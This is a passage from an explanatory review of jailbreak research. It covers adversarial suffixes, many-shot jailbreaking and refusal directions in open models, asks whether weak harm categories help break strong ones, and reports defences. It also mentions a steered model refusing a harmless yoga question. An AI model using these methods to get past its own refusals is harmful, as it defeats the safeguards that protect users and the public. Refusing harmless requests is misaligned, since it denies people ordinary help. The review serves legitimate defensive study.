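| Gemma 2 2B | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65% | 60% | 50% |

Across the three models, the suffixes worked on 27 of 60 new requests from the categories used to find them and 23 of 60 from other categories. The difference of four could easily be chance. In a separate set of 22 plain requests, the models Akar tested gave harmful answers to between 4.5% and 13.6%, so the suffixes seem to have had a real effect in the other categories.

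Akar also developed suffixes on one request from each of 22 categories, then tested them on 22 new requests from the same categories. The suffixes worked 42% of the time, close to the 38% for categories not used in development. Developing suffixes on every category had no obvious benefit, though the two tests used different requests.

The results depend heavily on what counts as success. The figures above come from a classifier that looks for harmful content. When Akar counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase, the rates for unseen categories rose to 60%, 100% and 80%. The suffixes prevented refusals more often than they produced harmful answers. Only the harmful answers would help an attacker who wants information about weapons, and even those may be wrong.

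Meade and colleagues also found that suffixes could work on new subjects in some older models. They developed suffixes on 25 requests and tried them on other collections, including 178 requests for hate speech and 40 about controversial topics such as vaccination. On models trained to refuse by imitating examples, most suffixes that worked on the original requests also worked on the new subjects. They helped about equally with hate speech, controversial topics and a mixed set of crimes, but less with one other collection of harmful questions. The researchers note that many requests in these collections are similar in length and style. A suffix that works on a new subject might still fail on a longer or differently worded request.

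### How far one suffix reaches

The searches by Akar and by Meade and colleagues used many requests at once, which encourages general suffixes. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) instead built about 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 harmful requests.

Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the 741 requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%. Success on 2% means only about 15 requests, which could all be closely related to the original one. A suffix that works on 60% of a varied collection almost certainly works in several categories, even though the search used only one request.

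Success rates also varied widely by model. In a smaller test, suffixes built for one request worked on an average of 35% of requests to Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 11% to Gemma 2 2B and 2% to Llama 3.1 8B.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also investigated why some suffixes work on so many requests. Language models use a mechanism called *attention* to carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones. Just before a model begins its answer, it processes a few fixed markers that separate the user's message from the reply. The researchers measured how much of the information reaching these markers came from the suffix and how much came from the harmful request. Successful suffixes supplied most of it, and the request's contribution shrank. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to dominate more strongly, with a correlation of 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest.

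This may explain why the subject of a request seems to matter so little. If the suffix crowds out the request at the point where the model starts to answer, the model has less information about whether the request concerns nerve gas or fraud. To test this, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the suffix to that point, and the attacks almost always failed. They also built a defence that weakens the strongest 1% of the signals from the user's text. It cut the success rate on a chosen set of attacks from 60% to 9% on Gemma, 16% on Qwen and 24% on Llama, and lowered scores on two tests of general ability by at most about two points.

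### What the AnchorRep defence adds

The AnchorRep defence also targets something that suffixes share. Wertheizer and colleagues gave a model a small amount of extra training to make its internal representations of harmful requests less like those of a second model. The training also kept its behaviour on harmless requests close to the original. They used 30 harmful requests and no attack strings.

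On Mistral, the success rate in the matrix experiment fell from 51.3% (223 successes) to 1.8% (8 successes). The researchers report that it fell for suffixes from every source category, and take this as evidence that the defence removed a weakness common to all of them. The result supports a shared weakness, since a defence that worked category by category should have left some gaps. But eight successes are too few to show whether any differences between categories remain. A model that had become more likely to refuse any request would also produce a similar result, and the defended Mistral refused about 4 percentage points more harmless requests on one test.

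In the larger test across five models, the defence reduced attack success rates in most categories. The rate fell from 6.8% to 3.2% for chemical and biological harm and from 14.2% to 7.7% for cybercrime. The defence did not help with copyright, where the rate rose from 0.6% to 1.1%. The researchers suggest that reproducing copyrighted text depends on memorised content, which the defence does not affect.

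The defense stopped nearly all attacks on Mistral only when they used existing suffixes. New suffixes, found by searching with full access to the defended model, succeeded on 40% of requests, down from 76% before the defense. Another type of attack, in which a second model keeps rewording the request, succeeded on 58% both before and after. The shared weakness that these suffixes exploit is therefore not the only way past Mistral's refusals.

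### Models on which suffixes mostly fail

Mistral was also the exception among the models in AnchorRep. Suffixes moved from one request to another worked less than 1% of the time on Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 7B, and 5.3% of the time on Qwen 1.5 14B. The appendix gives 58% for Mistral in this comparison and does not explain why this differs from 51.3%. Wertheizer and colleagues conclude that universal suffixes result from weak safety training and are not an inherent property of language models.

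That explanation fits Llama 3 well, since even suffixes built for that model and the specific request succeeded only 2% of the time, but it fits Vicuna poorly, where such suffixes succeeded 86% of the time, more often than on Mistral. Something other than strong defenses must have stopped the borrowed suffixes on Vicuna. They may have failed because they were built for other models.

Meade and colleagues tested the role of safety training more broadly, on 13 open models. Six had gone through *preference optimisation*, in which developers train a model to favour the better of two answers. The others had learned mainly by imitating example answers. Suffixes developed on the imitation-trained models had almost no effect on any of the six. Searching for suffixes directly on preference-optimised models often failed too. On Llama 2 13B, a search of up to 24 hours raised the share of unsafe answers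 by an average of only 4 percentage points.

Several of the models trained by imitation refused plain requests almost as reliably as the preference-optimised models, but searches for attack strings succeeded against them early.

But preference optimisation can't be the whole explanation. The researchers trained a small 1.3-billion-parameter model both ways, and the two versions were about equally easy to break. They suspect that model size or the amount of data also matters. And Niu and colleagues' strings broke Llama 2 7B in several categories, although it had preference optimisation. Those strings came from a different attack, so a model that resists one way of finding strings may not resist another.

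The tests that tried suffixes from one category on another all used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, most of them released in 2023 or 2024. The matrix covers one model with weak safety training. Meade and colleagues did test two closed models from that period, and found that suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but had little effect on GPT-4. None of these studies measured transfer between categories on a current commercial model, where a filter might also block the gibberish.

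### Does an easy start save effort?

The matrix shows that suffixes found on one category can work on others, but leverage also depends on how much searching it takes to find them. On Mistral, little searching was needed. In a further experiment, Wertheizer and colleagues stopped the search at different points and tried the resulting suffixes on eight other requests. Suffixes from a search one-fiftieth of the full length worked 30% of the time, compared with 36% for the full search. An attacker who can get most of the benefit from such a short search has little to gain from searching on an easier category first.

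*Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) uses a successful attack on an easier request as the starting point for harder ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that starting from existing attacks gives a search a strong head start, so this likely saves some effort. The head start would help more on a model where searches are slow and often fail.

This is the best evidence that suffixes give attackers leverage, because it concerns how much work the hard request still takes. But an attacker who breaks only one hard request might not save as much work as the first search took, while one who reuses the same starting point on fifty requests probably would.

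The saving in search effort may also have little to do with weak categories. The second search benefits from starting with a string that already works on something, and an attacker could get one from a published collection, from another model, or perhaps from the hard category itself. In the AnchorRep matrix, 37% of attempts succeeded even on chemical and biological requests, so an attacker could start with the easiest request about weapons instead of one about fraud or hate.

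## Many-shot jailbreaking: examples from some categories used against another

In *many-shot jailbreaking*, the attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful requests, then adds the request they want answered. The examples can come from any harm category, so researchers can use examples from one category and ask about another, or mix several categories. An adversarial suffix, by contrast, is gibberish and is linked to a category only by the request used to find it.

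Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tried the attack with up to 256 examples. The attack became practical in 2023, when the amount of text a model can read at once (its *context window*) grew from roughly an essay to several novels. On Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, the attack had no effect with five examples and worked consistently with 256.

The attack relies on *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. A model shown English words with their French translations will translate the next word. Similarly, a model shown hundreds of harmful questions with helpful answers becomes more likely to answer the next harmful question. Anil and colleagues found that as examples are added, performance on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic puzzles, improves in the same mathematical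 pattern as the attack's effectiveness. Jailbreaking larger models also took fewer examples, as expected if they learn better from prompts.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, studied how two small open models internally represent a harmful request. They kept the request fixed and added increasing numbers of examples in front of it. With one example, the request's representation was among those of other harmful requests. By 16 examples, it had gradually moved to the region of harmless ones. Chen and colleagues argue that the examples act like temporary training on the same harmful material. This comparison is approximate, because their derivation assumes that the examples' effect is small enough to approximate with a straight line.

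### The power law

The attack gets stronger at a predictable rate, which Anil and colleagues describe with a power law:

expected negative log-probability = C n^(−α) + K

The left-hand side measures how unlikely the model is to give a particular harmful answer, averaged over many requests. A lower value means a more successful attack, and zero would mean that the model is certain to give that answer. The symbols on the right are:

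- *n*, the number of examples in the prompt
- *C*, which sets how unlikely the harmful answer is when there are few examples
- *α*, the speed at which extra examples make it more likely
- *K*, a floor that remains however many examples the attacker adds

If K is zero, the law plots as a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. C sets the line's height (*intercept*) and α sets its steepness (*slope*).

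Suppose that for one request C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0.2. With 64 examples, the value is 8 ÷ √64 + 0.2 = 1.2, and the probability of the harmful answer is e^(−1.2), or about 30%. Now suppose that safety training doubles C to 16 and leaves the rest alone:

| Examples | Probability before training (C = 8) | Probability after training (C = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | almost 0% |
| 16 | 11% | 1.5% |
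| 64 | 30% | 11% |
| 256 | 50% | 30% |
| 1,024 | 64% | 50% |

After training, the attacker needs four times as many examples to get the same result. That factor depends heavily on the slope, α. If α were 0.1, the attacker would need 1,024 times as many examples when C doubled.

These invented numbers suit one-word answers, such as a yes or no on a personality questionnaire. For long answers, the measured values are in the hundreds because they reflect the probability of one exact wording.

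Anil and colleagues found similar slopes for all four of their very different categories of harmful request. This suggests that a model learns to comply at about the same rate whatever the examples are about. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer open model.

### The topic mismatch experiment

Most of these tests used examples from the same category as the final request. An attacker who wants help with a biological weapon may not have such examples, since someone who already had good answers on that subject would need the model less. Anil and colleagues therefore tested whether examples on other subjects would also work.

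They used about 2,500 requests in each of four categories. These are the percentages of harmful answers from Claude 2.0 when the examples and the request came from the same category:

| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

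The target category in the mismatch test was deception, which includes disinformation campaigns and fake reviews. Examples from discrimination alone failed, but examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception itself. Anil and colleagues suggest that a long enough prompt with varied enough examples might work as a jailbreak across all categories.

They then repeated the mixed version with each of the four categories as the target, always excluding examples from the target category. Against most targets, the attack was less effective than with same-category examples, though it kept improving as they added more examples. Deception, where mixed examples worked as well as same-category ones, was therefore a favourable case for the attack. The paper states that the overall pattern held for most categories, but these further tests only covered mixed examples.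 The finding that examples from a single other category fail comes from one pair, discrimination and deception.

A separate group within the team tested the attack on 200 requests in six categories from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 examples from mixed categories, the attack succeeded on 31% of requests to Claude 2.0, compared with 2% for the best attack that HarmBench's makers had tried on that model. Taking all the examples from the target's own category helped, mostly when there were few examples, but was not decisive. Success was lowest in the categories with the fewest requests, which also supplied the fewest examples to the mixed prompts. This is a further hint that examples from the target category help, though the researchers treat it as a flaw in the test and warn against concluding that the model is robust in those categories.

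### Did weak categories open a strong one?

Anil and colleagues varied the mix of subjects, but not how well the model defended each one. Their experiment therefore doesn't quite support the conclusion that several weak categories together can break another when one alone can't.

With eight examples or fewer, Claude 2.0 refused almost everything in all four categories, so none was weak in the ordinary sense. With 128 or more, discrimination and deception were the easiest to break. The failed attack used examples from one of these two against the other, and the successful mixture included violent and hateful content, the hardest of the four. A test of leverage would need examples from the easy categories and a request from the hardest. The closest result is the further test that targeted violent and hateful content, but its examples came from all three other categories at once.

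The mixed prompts may have worked because some of their examples looked like the answer the attacker wanted, not because the examples were varied. In the samples the paper prints, the answer about discrimination is an essay defending a prejudice, while the answers in the other categories, including deception, are numbered instructions. Trying violence alone and regulated goods alone against deception, with the same number of examples, would help settle this. If either worked, a single category would be enough.

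The source of the examples matters more for leverage. Anil and colleagues got theirs from an internal model that follows instructions but was not trained to refuse, and they note that an attacker could use an open model of the same kind. For the HarmBench test, they used published answers from 18 other models. Neither source required anyone to break a weak category on Claude 2.0 first.

An attacker needs fewer examples about weapons, which are scarce, because examples on common subjects can partly replace them. But strengthening the target model's refusals for hate or fraud would not reduce this advantage.

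### A test in which the subject hardly mattered

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) got a different result on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) with examples from one of six subjects, including adult content, cybersecurity and discrimination, or with a mixture. They then asked 50 harmful questions that the models had refused to answer when asked plainly.

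Examples about one subject didn't consistently work better than examples about another, and mixing subjects had no consistent advantage. The 50 questions were not divided by category, so the experiment doesn't show whether examples worked better on questions about the same subject.

Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. Meaningless filler text also worked. Prompt length had the largest effect. An attacker would therefore not need harmful examples from any category to jailbreak these models.

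Kim and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Anil and colleagues because of the examples. Kim and colleagues took theirs from public datasets, which the models may have seen in training, while Anil and colleagues generated new ones. Another important difference is that Kim and colleagues began their later prompts with a malicious instruction, because models mostly resisted the attack when the prompt began with a safe one. The malicious instruction is itself a jailbreak, and the long filler may simply have made the model worse at resisting it. In that case, the study measured something other than learning from examples.

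Before its instruction and safety training, Llama 3.1 8B became more vulnerable when given harmful examples but not harmless ones, as the in-context learning account predicts. After that training, it resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, which may have weakened the effect of harmful examples without fixing its weakness to long prompts.

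### What training and warnings did

Anil and colleagues tracked the power law while they trained models to be safe. Ordinary safety training raised the intercept, so the model became less likely to give a harmful answer when the prompt contained few examples. It did not reduce the slope, so additional examples continued to help the attacker at the same rate.

The researchers then trained against the attack, using prompts with up to ten examples, and tested on prompts with up to 30. The intercept again rose and the slope stayed about the same. They concluded that this kind of training delays the attack but doesn't prevent it. It might still be enough for a model with a limited context window, since a higher intercept can greatly increase the number of examples an attacker needs. But combining the attack with another jailbreak lowers the intercept again. A lasting defence would have to flatten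 the slope or raise the floor, K.

Adding a written warning before and after the user's prompt was much simpler and worked better, cutting the attack's success rate with 205 examples from 61% to 2%. The paper's main text gives these figures for deception alone, while its appendix describes 256 test questions from all the categories. The appendix is probably right, because 61% is closer to the attack's average success rate at that length across the four categories (59%) than to its rate for deception (73%). According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a post published with the research, the company had already put some mitigations in place and was still studying how changes to the prompt affect the model's usefulness.

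Putting 20 sample refusals before the attack helped far less, reducing its success rate only to 54%. Chen and colleagues put a single refusal *after* the harmful request and report large reductions in success for many-shot and other long-conversation attacks on models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference may come from the refusal's position, since the model reads it last.

The warning and the final refusal are both shared layers, so a developer can add them without strengthening any weak category.

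### Are current models still affected?

Anil and colleagues tested models from 2023, including GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Claude 2.0. Chen and colleagues' results imply that some long-context attacks still worked on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro without extra defences, but both models are now old.

The most recent evidence, from August 2026, concerns a related effect. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models eight examples of an assistant offering reckless advice about either money or extreme sports. They then asked 64 other questions, mostly on unrelated subjects, and counted how often the answers were harmful or malicious. For comparison, they presented the same advice as documents for the models to consult.

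On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the examples produced about 30 percentage points more bad answers than the documents, which had almost no effect. The gap remained when the researchers removed every question related to money, danger, medicine or crime. On xAI's Grok 4.1, the gap was about 11 points for the financial examples. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap.

Examples from one narrow subject can affect how some 2026 models behave on many others. Anil and colleagues found the opposite with discrimination, but the two studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues asked innocent questions and looked for bad advice. A model that gives reckless advice about moving abroad may still refuse to explain how to make a weapon.

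The effect on Gemini also did not follow the power law. It was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts because the model began to refuse. Most of the smaller open models that Liu and colleagues tested refused or became incoherent, and even 128 examples had no consistent effect. This suggests that a long run of harmful examples makes some newer models more likely to refuse, though confirming this would require a test with harmful requests.

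A warning worked here too. When Liu and colleagues told the model to continue in the style of the harmful answers, between 40% and 56% of its answers were bad. After they added a system message (the developer's standing instructions) marking that material as untrusted, the model gave no bad answers in four tests of 105 answers each. They did not test attackers who adapt to the message.

None of these studies repeats the topic mismatch experiment on a 2026 model, so it is unknown whether a mixture of examples from other categories would still get such a model to comply with harmful requests in a well-defended category.

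### Does compliance carry over to later requests?

Anil and colleagues note that the basic attack requires programming access, because consumer apps such as ChatGPT did not let users insert invented earlier turns. An app user might have to get the model to actually comply with harmful requests, which would be easiest in a weak category. If complying with a request about hate made the model more willing to answer a later one about weapons, the attacker could use the weak category to get the compliant earlier turns they could not insert.

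Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, tested whether a jailbreak early in a conversation affects later requests. They attacked 15 models, 14 of them open, with 320 harmful requests and four types of jailbreak. They followed each attack with a different harmful question in plain words, using ten such questions for each original request.

On average, the models answered 20% to 29% of these follow-ups, depending on the type of jailbreak, but the rates varied widely between models. Llama 2 7B answered 2% to 4%, Claude 3 Sonnet 3% to 11%, and Zephyr, a weakly defended open model, 65% to 72%.

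These numbers don't establish carry-over, because Yang and colleagues don't report how often each model answered the same follow-up questions in a fresh conversation. Zephyr might have answered most of them anyway. Many follow-ups also succeeded after the first attack had failed, so earlier compliance can't explain those answers. These successes made up about 10% of follow-ups on average, which would be between a third and a half of all successes. For one type of jailbreak on Claude 3 Sonnet, they account for practically every success.

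Yang and colleagues also counted the requests that failed in the first attack but were answered as follow-ups, which came to between 9% and 12% on average. Part of this gain for the attacker may come from extra tries, because each request appeared as a follow-up about ten times, in different conversations. When the researchers raised the number of follow-ups from 10 to 200 on two models, the gain almost doubled.

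The follow-ups were also not sorted by harm category. Yang and colleagues call them irrelevant to the first request, but a follow-up can differ from the first request and still be about the same category, such as hacking. To show that a weak category helps attackers in another, an experimenter would have to ask the same weapons question in a new conversation, after a harmless exchange, and after the model had complied with a request about hate. The harmless exchange is needed because Kim and colleagues found that harmless text could weaken refusals too.

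Liu and colleagues came close to this design on Gemini and Grok, although their final questions were harmless. They inserted the reckless advice into the conversation as the model's own earlier answers. This had little effect on either model unless the user also asked it to continue in the same way. Without that request, at most 4.8% of the later answers were bad. With it, the rate rose by about 45 percentage points on Gemini and reached 35% on Grok with the financial advice.

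## The refusal direction: whether all categories depend on one internal switch

Suffixes and many-shot prompts that work in one harm category sometimes work in others. This would be easy to explain if a model decided whether to refuse in the same way for every subject. In 2024, researchers studying the internals of open models reported that a single internal signal controls refusal. If every category relies on that signal, whatever weakens refusal for hate should also weaken it for weapons. Later work suggests that harm categories share much of the mechanism, but that the signals feeding into it differ between them.

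### What a refusal direction is

As a language model reads a request, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers called *activations*. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, uses 3,584 numbers per token. Each list can be treated as a point in space, where a *direction* is a way of moving from one point towards another. The usual way to find a *refusal direction*, whose strength governs whether the model refuses, is to compute a *difference-in-means* vector:

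direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

Here is an invented example with only two numbers per request:

| Requests | Average activation | Minus the harmless average |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Hate | (4, 5) | (3, 4) |
| Weapons | (5, 4) | (4, 3) |
| All harmful | (4.5, 4.5) | (3.5, 3.5) |

The refusal direction is the diagonal (3.5, 3.5). The further a request lies along it, the stronger its refusal signal. Removing the direction means subtracting each activation's component along it. The harmless average then moves to (0, 0), the hate average to (−0.5, 0.5) and the weapons average to (0.5, −0.5). The distance between the hate and harmless averages falls from 5 units to 0.7, so the model can barely distinguish hate requests from harmless ones.

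*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. In the example, the directions for hate and weapons have a cosine similarity of 0.96. They are almost the same, but each has a small part that lies outside the shared diagonal.

### The 2024 finding

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then used separate requests to choose the one that best controlled refusal.

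Removing that direction made the models much less likely to refuse 100 harmful requests from a public test. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Adversarial suffixes also suppress the direction, which suggests that some prompts work in a similar way to removing it.

Removing the direction didn't always disable refusal. In another test of 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 80% when it had no standing instructions from its developer, but to only 23% when it had them. Something other than the removed direction could still make the model refuse.

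Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful requests from several general collections. They showed that one direction has a large effect on refusal across a mixed set of harms, but not that refusals of hate and weapons requests depend on it equally.

### Do harm categories have their own directions?

In February 2026, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds concern harm, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others concern requests that are incomplete or that the model has no means of carrying out. These are some of the cosines on Gemma 2 9B:

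| Direction computed from | Cosine with hate speech | Cosine with help with crime |
|---|---|---|
| Help with crime | 0.92 | 1 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Mixed harmful requests from another dataset | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Incomplete requests | 0.42 | 0.40 |

The researchers conclude that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions. This is clearest for refusals unrelated to harm. The directions for hate and crime are only about 24 degrees apart, but the difference is probably real because estimates of the hate direction from different samples of requests had an average cosine of 0.99, equivalent to about 8 degrees.

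However, something other than subject may separate these directions. The direction for mixed harmful requests matched the hate direction less closely than the crime direction did, perhaps because the mixed requests came from another dataset with a different style. The researchers also subtracted the same pool of harmless requests when computing most of the directions, which tends to make them look more alike. None of the eleven directions was for weapons alone.

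Joad and colleagues then added each direction to the models' activations. At the strength they report for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones. They describe this as a single control knob. But differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses nearly everything. At a lower strength, the seven directions related to harm or content policy made Gemma refuse 96% to 100% of harmless requests, while the other four made it refuse 47% to 71%. The hate and crime directions had almost identical effects at every strength.

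The wording of the refusals varied more. With the direction for requests beyond its abilities, Gemma attributed all of its refusals to its limitations as an AI. With the hate direction, it cited safety or ethics in 72% of cases. These results fit the idea that the directions share a component that causes refusal and differ in their other components, though each direction was tested on only 25 requests.

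### What happens when a direction is removed

Removing the directions gave much less uniform results. These are the percentages of previously refused requests that each model stopped refusing:

| Direction removed | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.4 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| Help with crime | 14.1 | 39.1 | 48.3 |
| Even mixture of all eleven kinds, average of five samples | 45.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
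| Best general direction found | 81.1 | 69.5 | 87.1 |

According to the paper's appendix, the figures in the bottom row come from the best of several other ways of selecting requests, although the main text presents them as the result for an even mixture. The even mixtures did much worse on average.

Joad and colleagues interpret the top rows as poor transfer from one kind of refusal to the others. But on Gemma, removing the hate direction reversed only one refusal out of 227, and the test included hate requests, so the edit didn't disable hate refusals either. The result is therefore poor evidence that hate has a separate switch, because it can't show whether disabling hate refusals would affect other categories.

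In a more informative test, they removed one general safety direction from Gemma and gave it 47 requests of each kind, all of which it had originally refused. Gemma then refused none of the requests about hate or crime, but still refused 34% to 45% of those that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities. In this model, refusals of hate and crime requests seem to depend on something they share, while the other kinds of refusal also rely on something else.

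There may be several ways to switch refusal off even when all the requests are harmful. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for directions that control refusal, instead of computing them from averages. The researchers found *concept cones*, which contain every combination of a few basic directions in non-negative amounts. Each combination controls refusal. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested.

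This rules out a single direction as the full explanation, but it doesn't show that each harm category has its own direction. Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers combine them. So even if the refusal directions for two categories had a low cosine similarity, an attacker who weakened refusal in one might also affect the other.

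### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model might fail to refuse a harmful request because it doesn't recognise the harm, or because it recognises the harm and answers anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found different signals for harmfulness and refusal. The harmfulness signal is clearest at the last token of the user's request, and the refusal signal is clearest at the end of the whole prompt, just before the model answers.

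To test whether the signals have different effects, researchers asked models whether harmless requests could cause harm. Adding the harm direction tended to change the answer from no to yes. Adding the refusal direction usually left the answer at no, even though it made models refuse the requests themselves. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed strong.

*HARC* (2026) found that some types of jailbreak suppress the harm signal and others suppress the refusal signal. Jailbreaks that suppress the refusal signal could work in any harm category. Those that suppress the harm signal may be harder to reuse across categories, because the features that make a weapons request look dangerous may differ from those that make a hateful request look dangerous.

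In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (September 2026), Park, Jeong and colleagues measured how much of the harm signal is specific to a category. They used eleven categories and three models similar in size to those in Joad and colleagues' study. They paired each harmful request with a similarly worded harmless one, such as a request about growing cannabis with one about growing tomatoes.

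For each category, they computed a harm direction and subtracted the part along a general harm direction. In the two-number example above, this would leave (−0.5, 0.5) for hate. They then added these remainders to harmless requests to see whether the model judged the requests harmful and whether it refused them.

The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects on the models' judgements of harm. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and the rest had little effect. The order of these effects was similar across models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97, but the order of effects on refusals was less consistent, at 0.59 to 0.80.

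In Qwen 2.5 7B, at least, a category can have a strong harm signal that adds little to refusal. The hate remainder caused a 60.6-percentage-point increase in the share of harmless requests judged harmful, but led the model to refuse only 1.0% of harmless requests. For illegal activity, the figures were 5.1 points and 7.1%. These refusal rates amount to about one and seven requests out of 100, so the exact difference is uncertain, though a second set of 100 requests gave similar results.

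The remainders also tended to increase the general harm signal in later layers, even though they contained none of it when the researchers added them. Category-specific information therefore seems to feed into the shared mechanism.

### What does the refusal decision depend on?

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested whether refusal uses a model's wider moral understanding or only a narrow signal of harm. The main experiment used 42 pairs of closely matched requests on OLMo-3 7B, an open model. Swapping activations between the two requests in a pair changed both the model's moral judgement and its tendency to refuse. Swapping only the part that carries moral content reproduced 66% of the effect on judgement but 24% of the effect on refusal. The harm direction alone reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, about as much as the moral content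 did.

In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the moral content reproduced 79% of the effect on judgement and 85% of the effect on refusal. A narrow harm signal could be a single point of failure for many categories on OLMo, while Llama might still detect a disguised weapons request through other moral cues. But the OLMo gap is uncertain, because a confidence interval for the main contrast included zero and OLMo refused only about 17% of even the most severe requests in one test.

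In all three models with a direct comparison, the refusal direction had low cosine similarity to the direction for moral judgement: 0.10 on OLMo, 0.08 on Llama and 0.32 on Qwen. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' claim that a model's assessment of a request doesn't always determine whether it refuses.

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (November 2026) showed that damaging one kind of refusal can leave another mostly intact. They compared Gemma 2 9B's refusals of harmful requests, such as those about drugs and weapons, with its refusals to reveal its own instructions. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine of 0.25. Their cosines with a direction computed by Arditi and colleagues' method were 0.68 and 0.24, respectively.

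Removing features linked to harmful content cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Removing features linked to questions about the model cut refusals of those questions from 100% to 35%, with refusals of harmful requests at 95%. Each test used only 10 to 20 requests, and only one of the two kinds of refusal concerns harm. Separating refusals about hate from refusals about weapons could be much harder, given how close the directions for hate and crime were in Joad and colleagues' work.

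### A shared switch with unequal inputs

Even if every category used exactly the same switch, an attack that works on hate could still fail on weapons. Suppose that a model refuses whenever its refusal signal is above 4, and that an attack lowers the signal by the same amount for every request:

| Category | No attack | Weak attack (−2) | Strong attack (−6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 5, refuses | 3, answers | −1, answers |
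| Weapons | 9, refuses | 7, refuses | 3, answers |

In this invented example, every attack that breaks refusal on weapons also breaks it on hate, but some attacks break it only on hate. Weapons has no separate protection and stays safer under moderate attack only because its signal is stronger. This is one possible reason the models in the MLCommons benchmark remained somewhat safer on weapons than on hate when attacked.

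A weak category could also give an attacker useful feedback. In the example, an attacker who tests only weapons requests sees only refusals until the attack lowers the signal by 5. If the attacker tests hate requests too, the attack succeeds on those once it lowers the signal by 1, and the attacker can try to improve it from there.

This saves effort only if weak attacks can develop into strong ones. The best way to make hateful requests look harmless might be useless for weapons requests, in which case early success would mislead the attacker. Someone attacking an open model could also measure the refusal signal on weapons requests directly, without needing feedback from hateful ones.

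### Editing a model and sending it a prompt

Most of this evidence comes from researchers editing activations, which is more powerful than anything a user can do through a chat window. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer and token, whatever the request. A prompt has to produce that change through its text alone, and may succeed for one request but not another.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* proves that if two simple networks always give the same outputs but arrange their activations differently, an attack on the input harms both equally, while an attack on the activations usually doesn't. In experiments with language models, attacks on the activations mostly failed when the researchers moved them to another model.

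Within a single model, one edit can affect every request because all harm categories share the same activation space. A text attack is not guaranteed to do this, so an edit's success across categories is weak evidence that a prompt will also work across them.

A role-play prompt might weaken refusal whatever the subject, much as a general edit to the model's activations can. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) found that pushing a model towards a compliant persona suppresses refusal in its late layers, although the experiment did this by changing the activations directly.

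Attackers who can edit a model have little reason to start with a weak category. Arditi and colleagues' method needed harmful requests but no harmful answers, so an attacker would not have to get the model to produce them first.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to the largest commercial systems. Arditi and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters, but Joad and Park and their colleagues compared categories only in models of 7 to 9 billion. A larger model could have more ways of recognising the same harm. Commercial systems may also have separate filters.

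### Can transfer between models explain transfer between categories?

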